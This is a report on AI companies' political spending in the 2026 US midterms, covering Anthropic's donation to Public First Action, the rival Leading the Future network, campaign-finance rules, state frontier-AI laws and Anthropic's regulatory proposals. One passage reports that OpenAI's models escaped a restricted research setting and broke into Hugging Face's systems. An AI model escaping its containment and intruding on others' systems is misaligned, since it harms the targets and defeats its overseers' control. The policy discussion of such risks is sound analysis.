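# Anthropic, OpenAI and the 2026 US midterms: the $20 million donation to Public First Action and the contest with Leading the Future

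## The two companies, the fight over state AI laws and the rules for political money

Two networks of political groups spent heavily in the November 2026 US midterm elections to influence how government regulates artificial intelligence. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is one of the main funders of the first network, Leading the Future. The second formed around Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI safeguards. On 12 February 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, and the press reported it as the start of an election fight between Anthropic and OpenAI. The accuracy of that description depends largely on who gave the money and what the law let each recipient do with it.

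OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Brockman and Sam Altman, now its chief executive, among the founders. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, became chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei became president. The founders wanted a company organised around the safety of the systems it built, but its Claude models compete directly with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a case study from a group that wants tighter limits on political money, values each company at close to $1 trillion. Both are preparing to list their shares on a stock exchange, so regulators' decisions matter a great deal to both.

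### What each kind of political money can buy

According to the Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), an individual may give a candidate for federal office up to $3,500 per election, with the primary and the general election counted separately. Corporations may not give to federal candidates, so anyone who wants to spend millions has to do it outside the campaigns.

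The usual way to do that is an **independent expenditure**, which is spending that urges votes for or against a candidate and isn't coordinated with any campaign. Individuals, companies, unions and political committees may make independent expenditures of any size, but foreign nationals and federal contractors may not make any. The Federal Election Commission's *Making independent expenditures* sets out two tests. The first is that, whatever the advertiser intended, the advertisement must either contain a phrase such as "vote for" or "defeat" or leave a reasonable person no other way to read it than as a call to elect or reject someone.

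The second test, independence, is more permissive than it sounds. An advertisement counts as coordinated only if an outsider pays for it, its content falls into one of several listed categories, and the payer has dealt with the campaign in a specified way, such as running the advertisement at the candidate's request or having a substantial discussion of the campaign's plans. Coordinated advertisements count against the contribution limits. But outside groups may freely use speeches, press releases and anything else a campaign has put on its website, so a candidate can let them know what she needs without speaking to them. The payer must name itself in the advertisement and report the spending to the commission, in some cases within 24 or 48 hours.

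A **super PAC** is a political committee built to make independent expenditures. It may raise and spend unlimited sums, including money from companies, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It must also report its donors. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces the form to two court rulings in 2010. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to pay for independent expenditures out of their own funds. Two months later, in *SpeechNow*, a federal appeals court held that the government could not cap donations to a group that makes only independent expenditures. Supporters see the result as a gain for free speech, while critics see many super PACs as extensions of the campaigns they help. Super PACs made $2.7 billion of independent expenditures in the 2023–24 cycle, according to the Federal Election Commission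 (2025).

Public First Action, by contrast, is a **501(c)(4)**, a tax-exempt "social welfare" nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. Individuals and companies may give it as much as they like. It can't give to candidates, but it may lobby without limit and may do some election work, including independent expenditures, so long as that is not its primary activity. Such a group reports information about its substantial donors to the tax authorities, but the public generally does not learn who they are (Chung 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). A donor can choose to name itself, as Anthropic did.

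A 501(c)(4) can also buy advertisements that praise or attack a politician over an issue without asking for a vote. Election reporting rules often don't cover these. The rules apply to such ads on television and radio only within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, and never apply to them online.

**Dark money** is political spending whose original donors are not disclosed to the public. Super PACs name their donors in public filings, but dark money can still pass through them. USAFacts' *Dark money definition* explains that a donor can give to a nonprofit, which then gives to a super PAC, and the super PAC's report names only the nonprofit. This has become the main channel for dark money. Massoglia (2025), in *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion*, an analysis for the Brennan Center, found that $1.3 billion of the dark money in the 2024 federal elections went to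 super PACs, while nonprofits with undisclosed donors spent about $43 million directly and reported it to the commission. The Brennan Center campaigns for fuller disclosure, but its $1.9 billion total is probably too low, because nobody can track radio advertisements, payments to influencers and much of what runs on streaming services. Both AI networks contain super PACs and at least one nonprofit, so a list of super PAC donors won't always show where the money originally came from.

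### How state AI laws became an election issue

Congress had passed no general law on AI by 2025, and state legislatures had begun to write their own. Much of the industry objected to the prospect of many differing state AI laws, which it called a patchwork. It sought preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject.

In May 2025, House Republicans added a very broad clause to Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI. The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). The clause exempted laws that carry a criminal penalty but otherwise covered any state law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, according to wording quoted by IAPP,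 an association of privacy professionals. Supporters said the pause would give Congress time to write a national law and would protect the American lead in AI. Opponents pointed out that it would override existing state rules on issues such as deepfakes and discrimination in automated hiring, with no federal rules to replace them.

The clause faced an obstacle in the Senate, where budget bills may not include provisions that are mainly about something else. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the ban as a funding condition, so that states wanting additional federal broadband money would have to pause AI regulation. The new version met the Senate's rules, but many state officials still opposed it. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, listed 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Cruz then agreed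 on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. It cut the pause to five years and exempted some laws, including ones protecting children. Blackburn abandoned the deal within days and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in a motion to strike the clause. The Senate approved the motion by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

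The 99-1 vote overstates how settled the question was. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, noted that Cruz himself voted to strike the clause after his compromise failed. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support, and even Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, said that only hours earlier it had looked likely to survive. The split among Republicans is probably better evidence than the vote count of where things stood. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side, lists both the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress as opponents of the clause. Preemption had no reliable majority in either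 party, but Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee where the clause began, promised to keep working for it.

The states went ahead with their own laws, and on 29 September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented it as filling a gap left by the federal government and as a model for the country. The law requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage serious risks. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the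 heaviest duties.

Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally.

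All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees responsible for managing these risks who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for failing to follow its own framework.

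SB 53 gives no official the power to approve or block a model's release. Large developers mostly write their own safety rules, and the state enforces them. The act also leaves room for a national standard. California may accept compliance with equivalent federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, and the act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, six weeks after Anthropic announced its donation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as close to SB 53 in many respects. Like SB 53, it puts the most demanding duties on large frontier developers, which must publish a risk framework and follow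 it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The two laws differ mostly in enforcement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident; California's ordinary deadline is 15 days. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

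On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that they judge to impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", in place of "50 discordant State ones". An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, however. Hochul signed the RAISE Act after the order was issued, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Secure preemption still required an act of Congress, so anyone with a stake in state AI laws had a reason to care who was elected to Congress in November 2026.

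### The crypto industry's example

The cryptocurrency industry had already shown how a business might change Congress. Its super PAC, Fairshake, and affiliated groups spent about $135 million in 2024, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. Fairshake helped candidates who were friendly to crypto and attacked those who were hostile. A person familiar with the approach told the *New Yorker* that it would "tear you apart" if you were on the wrong side.

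The advertisements often had nothing to do with crypto. One called a candidate a liar and a bully, and falsely suggested that she had taken money from the drug and oil industries. An employee of Coinbase, a crypto exchange and major Fairshake donor, said the aim was to threaten what politicians were most sensitive about, their re-election. This suited the industry because most voters cared little about its concerns. A super PAC could attack a candidate on whatever subject would do the most damage, and other politicians would still understand why.

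Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million … push*, recalls that Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost California's Senate primary, and worked to unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a crypto sceptic, who also lost. Fairshake won nearly all the races it entered, but that record is weaker evidence of its influence than it looks. The group could choose races it expected to win, and Brown was defending his seat in a state that Trump carried comfortably. Fairshake may have had more effect on politicians it never attacked, though this is harder to measure. Transformer argues that many went easy on crypto to avoid becoming the next target, and the Congress elected in 2024 soon began passing bills that the industry wanted.

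Some of the people behind Fairshake used the same method for AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of Fairshake's largest donors, helped launch Leading the Future in August 2025, and Josh Vlasto, a Fairshake spokesman and strategist, became one of its two leaders. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) described the backers as drawing directly on crypto's success in 2024. But few voters in 2024 had strong feelings about crypto, whereas by early 2026 many worried that AI would raise their energy bills or take their jobs. A Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Fairshake had also faced no wealthy opponent on its own issue.

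## The announcement of 12 February 2026 and how the press reported it

Anthropic (2026) announced in a short post on its website that it was donating $20 million to Public First Action. It described the group as "a new bipartisan 501(c)(4)" that would support public education about AI, promote safeguards and help keep America ahead in the technology.

Most of the post was about the risks of AI and how fast it was improving. Anthropic wrote that people were already using AI to automate cyberattacks and might one day use it to help make dangerous weapons. It added that powerful systems might take harmful actions that their users never intended and could not control. To show how fast models were improving, the company said it had redesigned a difficult hiring test for software engineers several times because successive models kept defeating it. It also cited a poll in which 69% of Americans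 thought the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of ...".

Anthropic added that there were "no official guardrails in place". This was overstated, because California's SB 53 had been in force for six weeks. The complaint applied only to the federal government.

In the brief political part of the post, Anthropic wrote that few organised efforts existed to mobilise people and politicians who understood the stakes, while "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts". The post was no more specific about opponents, naming neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future, and it did not mention an election or a candidate. Public First Action would work with politicians of any party who shared its policy priorities, which included transparency rules for AI developers and opposition to preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Anthropic denied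 that these policies were for its own benefit, saying they would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

### The Super Bowl dispute

Four days earlier, Anthropic had run Super Bowl commercials mocking OpenAI, which had confirmed on 16 January that it would soon introduce advertising in ChatGPT. On 4 February Anthropic released four commercials imagining ads in chatbot conversations, two of them for broadcast during the game, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). Each opened with a single word on the screen, such as "Betrayal" or "Treachery". A person then asked for personal advice from a human playing a chatbot and got a sales pitch.

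TechRadar's *'I wonder why Anthropic would go for something so clearly dishonest'* describes one commercial in which a man wants help communicating with his mother, and a therapist figure recommends an invented dating service called Golden Encounters. In another, a fitness trainer promotes shoe insoles. The slogan was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

The commercials exaggerated OpenAI's plan. OpenAI intended to put labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers, said they would not influence the answers, and ruled them out in conversations about health or politics. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test began in the United States on 9 February, the day after the game, but Ars Technica and TechRadar had reported that it was already under way.

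Anthropic made a more careful argument in *Claude is a space to think*, a blog post that accompanied the campaign. It said that even advertisements kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to keep people chatting for longer, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. It also accepted that other AI companies "might reasonably reach different conclusions", a concession that the television advertisements left out.

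Altman replied on X the day the commercials came out. In his post, which Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) reproduces in full, he called them funny but "so clearly dishonest", because OpenAI "would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them". He also wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", blocked companies it disliked from using its coding product, and wanted "to write the rules themselves for what people can and can't use AI for". He warned against relying on "one authoritarian company". OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, wrote: "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control."

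Altman seems to have been thinking more of Anthropic's terms of use than of legislation. But the company's opponents in Washington were making a similar complaint about its policy work. David Sacks, who oversaw AI policy at the White House, had accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, or trying to shape regulation to serve itself.

Brockman joined in on the day of the game by reposting an OpenAI employee who had written that he preferred his company's positive outlook to Anthropic's negative one. Brockman added the comment "A fundamental difference in our respective outlooks on AI." Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash signals we've entered AI's trash*, treated exchanges like this as a change of tone, since OpenAI had previously avoided naming Anthropic in public. Daniela Amodei told a television interviewer that the campaign was not about OpenAI or "any other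 company other than us". That is hard to believe, because the campaign appeared less than three weeks after OpenAI confirmed its advertising plans.

Altman's response probably prolonged the dispute. The marketing professor Scott Galloway thought a market leader made a mistake by writing an essay-length rebuttal of a smaller competitor, because it confirmed that the competitor was a serious threat (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam*). When Anthropic announced its donation on the Thursday after the game, technology reporters had already spent a week covering the two companies' quarrel.

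### A fight between companies or a fight over policy

The New York Times focused on the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. In a passage quoted by Political Wire, it reported that the donation "effectively kicks off a new conflict between the rivals" in the midterms. It described the opposing super PACs as backed by "OpenAI's leaders and investors", and did not say that OpenAI itself was funding them.

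Other outlets did not make that distinction. In *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026), Semafor wrote under paired photographs of Dario Amodei and Altman that Anthropic was "setting up a fight with rival and top political spender OpenAI". The Guardian wrote below the headline of *Anthropic to Donate $20 Million to US Political Group Backing AI Regulation* (2026) that the move put Anthropic "in opposition to ChatGPT maker OpenAI".

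Futurism, which drew on the Times story, gave the most dramatic account, writing that Anthropic was "ramping up its war with bitter rival OpenAI". It also said Public First Action's mission was "preventing political power from being concentrated in OpenAI", though Anthropic listed no such aim.

The news agency AFP's coverage fell somewhere in between. Pigman (2026), in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, called Leading the Future "OpenAI-backed" in the opening sentence, but later named its backers as Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz, Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir, and Perplexity, an AI search company. That list fits poorly with the idea of a contest between two companies, especially since Perplexity's search product competes with ChatGPT. Much of the story dealt with Anthropic's poor relations with the Trump administration and with the attempts to override state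 AI laws.

Three outlets, including Axios and Reuters, put policy first. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* called the company "an outlier in the industry" and contrasted it with its peers in general. Rozen's Reuters story, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation*, described two political groups that disagreed about state AI laws. It mentioned OpenAI only as Brockman's employer and as a company Andreessen Horowitz had invested in.

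Bloomberg described a struggle between "AI safety advocates" and a "billionaire-backed" super PAC. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* discussed OpenAI mainly as a company that, like Andreessen Horowitz, had lobbied against state AI safety rules. That lobbying reflects a real policy disagreement with Anthropic, regardless of who funded Leading the Future.

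### Checking the reports against the record

The outlets also differed on what Public First Action was and what the $20 million was for.

| Outlet | Description of Public First Action | Purpose of the $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, quoted by Political Wire | "a new super PAC operation" | To oppose super PACs backed by OpenAI's leaders and investors |
| Pigman, AFP | "a competing super PAC" | Not specified, but the group planned to back 30 to 50 candidates |
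| Semafor | "a super PAC focused on AI safety and regulation" | Not specified |
| Futurism | "a new super PAC", and later a "dark money" nonprofit | "backing favored candidates" |
| Axios | "a bipartisan advocacy group" tied to two super PACs | Not specified, but the two super PACs planned to back candidates |
| Rozen, Reuters | "a political group" | "to back U.S. political candidates" |
| Birnbaum, Bloomberg | "a political advocacy group" | For "candidates who favor AI safety", according to the headline |

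Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), as Anthropic's post correctly said, not a super PAC. "Super PAC operation" is defensible as a loose name for the whole Public First network, which does include super PACs. But calling Public First Action itself a super PAC wrongly implied that it existed mainly to fight elections and would have to report its donors. Pigman called the group a super PAC, then noted in the next sentence that its funders could remain anonymous. Fortune repeated the mistake a week after the announcement.

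Rozen attributed the more important claim, about candidates, to "a company statement", but Anthropic's statement contained no such promise. Anthropic (2026) said in July that neither this donation nor a second one could be used to influence any candidate's election.

The reporters' inference was still natural. On the day of the donation, Public First Action announced advertisements supporting Marsha Blackburn, the senator who had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws and was running for governor of Tennessee. One of its allied super PACs, Defending Our Values, announced advertisements for Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska senator seeking re-election. Public First Action had disclosed no other money by then, according to Birnbaum. Reporters who saw the $20 million gift and the advertisements on the same morning would probably connect them, and Anthropic did not caution against this in its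 post.

Pigman wrote that Leading the Future had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 "according to official filings". The filings, which had been public for two weeks, showed less than half of that. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that the group had declared $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the total at $50.8 million. The $125 million was the group's own figure and included money raised by affiliated organisations, among them nonprofits that do not report their fundraising to the commission.

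Rozen correctly credited the $125 million figure to a spokesperson. Axios and Semafor gave it without that attribution, and Birnbaum's story presented it as the amount Leading the Future planned to spend in 2026. Bloomberg Government used $50 million on the same day that AFP used $125 million. Futurism told readers that the group had publicly disclosed only about half of what it was said to have raised.

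Anthropic's $20 million was about a sixth of the larger figure but two-fifths of the smaller one, so the choice of figure affected how evenly matched the two sides appeared. The larger figure is probably the better guide to what the whole network had to spend, but it came from Leading the Future and outsiders could not check it.

### Why the two-company story caught on, and how much of it was true

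A fight between Anthropic and OpenAI was much easier to explain than one between two sets of similarly named committees. Readers knew ChatGPT, many had just seen or heard about the Super Bowl commercials, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI after disagreements about safety and commercial strategy. WYSU (2026), a public radio station in Ohio, pointed out that the companies competed for funding and staff as well as customers. At the time of the game, according to Goldman, OpenAI was worth roughly $500 billion and Anthropic was raising money at a reported valuation of $350 billion. The companies had released competing flagship models the week before.

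Much of the story was also accurate. Anthropic was the donor on one side. Rozen reported that two former members of Congress had set up Public First Action to counter Leading the Future, so Anthropic's gift was a move against Leading the Future. On the other side, Brockman and his wife Anna had each given Leading the Future $12.5 million, together half of what it declared for 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, supplied nearly all the rest in two gifts of the same size. The companies also disagreed about state regulation, and their leaders had been publicly rude about each other for the past week.

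Anthropic gave corporate money and announced the donation under its own name. OpenAI, which wrote to its staff about the subject on the day of the announcement, says it gave nothing. It is not among the leading donors to Leading the Future listed in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which covers contributions up to 31 March 2026. By that date, Andreessen and Horowitz had doubled their gifts to $25 million each, while the Brockmans' contributions had stayed the same, reducing the couple's share of the total from a half to a third. Based on donations alone, "Andreessen Horowitz-backed" would have been a better label for the super PAC than "OpenAI-backed".

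The Times also dated the start of the conflict too late by tracing it to Anthropic's donation. Leading the Future had already spent hundreds of thousands of dollars against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI safety law and was running for Congress. In January, before Anthropic donated, NOTUS described Public First as a rival network with its own candidates to support.

Later coverage mostly kept the simpler version, a contest between the two companies. On 19 February, when Public First Action's Democratic arm began spending in support of Bores, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) called his district "the first battleground for rival AI companies". Quartz wrote that Anthropic was "following OpenAI's path in deepening its political footprint". A later Times article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Powerful A.I. Super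 PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections*, described "effectively a proxy war" between the companies, which allows that others were doing the fighting but still suggests that both companies were behind them. By June, WYSU was using the heading "Corporate rivals fund opposing super PACs". However, Anthropic said its donations could not pay for election work, and OpenAI said it had made no donations.

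## Anthropic's case for regulation

Anthropic's argument starts with the claim that AI advances faster than legislation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. Congress can take that long to pass a single law. If it waits until a danger is obvious, models may be several generations more advanced by the time a rule takes effect.

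The company worries that people will misuse models and that models will act against their users' intentions. Its main evidence for the first danger was its Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software flaws in 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic released the model only to a limited group of cyber defenders so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. The second danger seemed more remote in February. In July, however, OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted research setting and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

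Anthropic could choose to hold Mythos Preview back, but no federal law required a competitor to do the same. When it endorsed California's SB 53, Anthropic (2025) warned that without legal duties, companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". A rule that binds every large developer removes the competitive advantage of cutting those programs. This is probably the strongest part of the case, because it holds even if every company would prefer to be careful.

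The usual objection to early rules is that they may miss the real dangers and waste effort. Amodei accepted that this was a serious risk in 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic made the same objection to a California bill at the time.

### The four priorities of February 2026

Anthropic's post announcing the donation describes each of its four policy priorities in a line or two, so most of the detail about what they mean in practice comes from the company's other documents.

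Anthropic had already proposed a federal transparency law in 2025. It would have required large developers to publish how they assess and reduce serious risks, and to release a "system card" with each model describing the tests and their results. California's SB 53 already imposed similar duties, and most of the leading American developers are based in the state, so a federal law would mainly have made those duties uniform across the country.

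In February, Anthropic did not say how strong federal safeguards would have to be before Congress preempted, or overrode, state laws. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported on 10 June that the company was now asking for a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, which it defined as one at least as strong as its own new proposals. Anthropic wanted even that law to override only state rules on the same safety functions. States would keep control of areas such as child safety and consumer protection, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary published alongside Amodei's essay. Anthropic said no proposal in Congress went as far as it wanted on blocking dangerous models. In practice, Anthropic therefore opposed every form of preemption on offer, though it said it preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws.

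The third priority is export controls, which would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) argued that selling such chips threatened the American lead far more than a state law covering only the largest companies did. Pigman reported that he also visited the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren to lobby for a ban. By July 2026 Anthropic also wanted tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and action against "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic refuses to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies and says this costs it revenue. But the controls would also slow its Chinese competitors, so they serve its commercial interests as well as national security.

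The last of Anthropic's priorities was "targeted regulation" of AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It proposed no specific rules in February, but in June it suggested that developers test their models for these dangers and that governments prepare for attacks whatever their source, for instance by screening orders for synthetic genes and strengthening the software that runs the internet. In June it also added loss of control over AI systems, which the February post had warned about but not included among the risks to regulate.

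### The source of the 69% figure

Anthropic cited "recent polling" to show that the public agreed with it. The figure and wording match Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a telephone poll of 1,562 adults conducted between 3 and 7 April 2025, ten months before the announcement. In that poll, 69% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, 15% thought it was doing enough, and 16% gave no opinion.

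Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated the question in March 2026 and found that 74% said the government was doing too little and 13% said it was doing enough, so the earlier poll's age had not made Anthropic's case look stronger than it was.

The wording is a bigger limitation, because respondents were giving a view on "the use of AI" in general. The survey covered subjects such as job losses, AI screening of loan applications and AI's effect on young people's ability to think for themselves. Quinnipiac did not ask about biological weapons or models escaping control, or whether Congress or the states should write the rules. The poll shows that most Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but not whether they wanted the rules Anthropic proposed.

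### Anthropic's record on particular bills

In 2024 Anthropic opposed giving governments several powers that it now wants them to have. The California bill SB 1047 would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans that met certain standards. The state could have sued a developer whose plan fell short, even if nobody had been harmed. A new agency would have issued guidance.

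On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it did not support the bill in that form. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might enforce useless ones. It wanted legislators to drop the new agency and let companies decide what went into their plans. Under its proposal, a developer whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability.

Legislators made many of the changes. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was "not certain of this". Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Amodei later told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that the company had "mixed feelings" about the bill.

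Anthropic was firmer about the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei opposed it in a New York Times article on 5 June 2025, calling it shortsighted and too broad (Edwards, 2025, *In 10 years, all bets are off*).

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The law was close to what Anthropic had asked for a year earlier, since companies write their own safety plans and the state holds them to what they publish. Its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents was also what Anthropic had wanted in place of SB 1047's 72 hours. Anthropic still thought the law should require more detail about tests and let regulators update the rules.

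Anthropic's record on New York's RAISE Act is less consistent. In June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, complained that the bill's key definitions were too broad or unclear and that it "represents a real risk to smaller companies", according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Amodei's 2026 essay nevertheless lists the act among the laws Anthropic helped to pass. The Public First network later supported the congressional campaign of the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores.

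The two positions are compatible, because Governor Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill close to SB 53. But those changes removed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Six months after Hochul signed the bill, Anthropic was asking for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditors check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. The technology industry opposed the bill, except for Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Show Your Work*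 (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

Anthropic also opposed a separate Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, told Wired that the bill was a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", as quoted by Gizmodo.

### From transparency to a power to block models

By its second donation in July 2026, Anthropic was saying that "transparency alone is insufficient". Amodei had explained the change in his June essay. Until 2025 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so he thought governments should first make companies disclose what they were finding, then use that evidence to write more precise laws. In his view, Mythos Preview showed that it was time for those laws.

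Anthropic had allowed for such a change in its August 2024 letter. It wrote that prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years, "when best practices are better established", and gave aerospace and cars as examples of industries where such rules worked. Less than two years later, Amodei proposed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, as a model for AI.

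But best practices were still not well established. In its Advanced AI Framework, the detailed proposal published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". The company had changed its mind because the danger was growing faster than anyone's ability to test for it. That is a reasonable ground for acting sooner, but it does not address Anthropic's 2024 objection that a government might enforce the wrong precautions.

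The framework is written mainly for Congress. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

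To let outsiders verify their claims, developers would publish summaries of the results and a report on their overall risks every six months. Each would also have to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would get access to the unredacted report and the company's most capable models, then publish a review saying where it disagreed. Anthropic expected some companies to look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and that highly rated ones be assigned at random in the most important cases.

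Developers that skipped evaluations or failed to report incidents would face civil penalties that increased with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

Anthropic was least definite about the power to block a model, for which it offered several options. Under one, a government agency could act when a developer had not completed the required reports, or when its evaluator lacked the independence, skill or access to do the job properly. It could also act when the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The agency could then fine the developer or forbid it to release further models until it had fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

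Some of the optional safeguards would narrow this power considerably. Congress could require the agency to go to court for each remedy and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. A regulator convinced that a model was dangerous would then have no remedy if the company and a qualified evaluator had both concluded otherwise.

Amodei's comparison with the FAA makes the proposal sound stricter than it might turn out to be. The FAA must approve a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, but under the framework developers would not need government approval before releasing a model. In July Anthropic called the framework "the strongest policy proposal from any frontier lab or policymaker to date". The original RAISE bill was stronger in at least this respect, because it would have banned the deployment of dangerous models.

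### The charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then at the White House, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay in which Clark described advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature".

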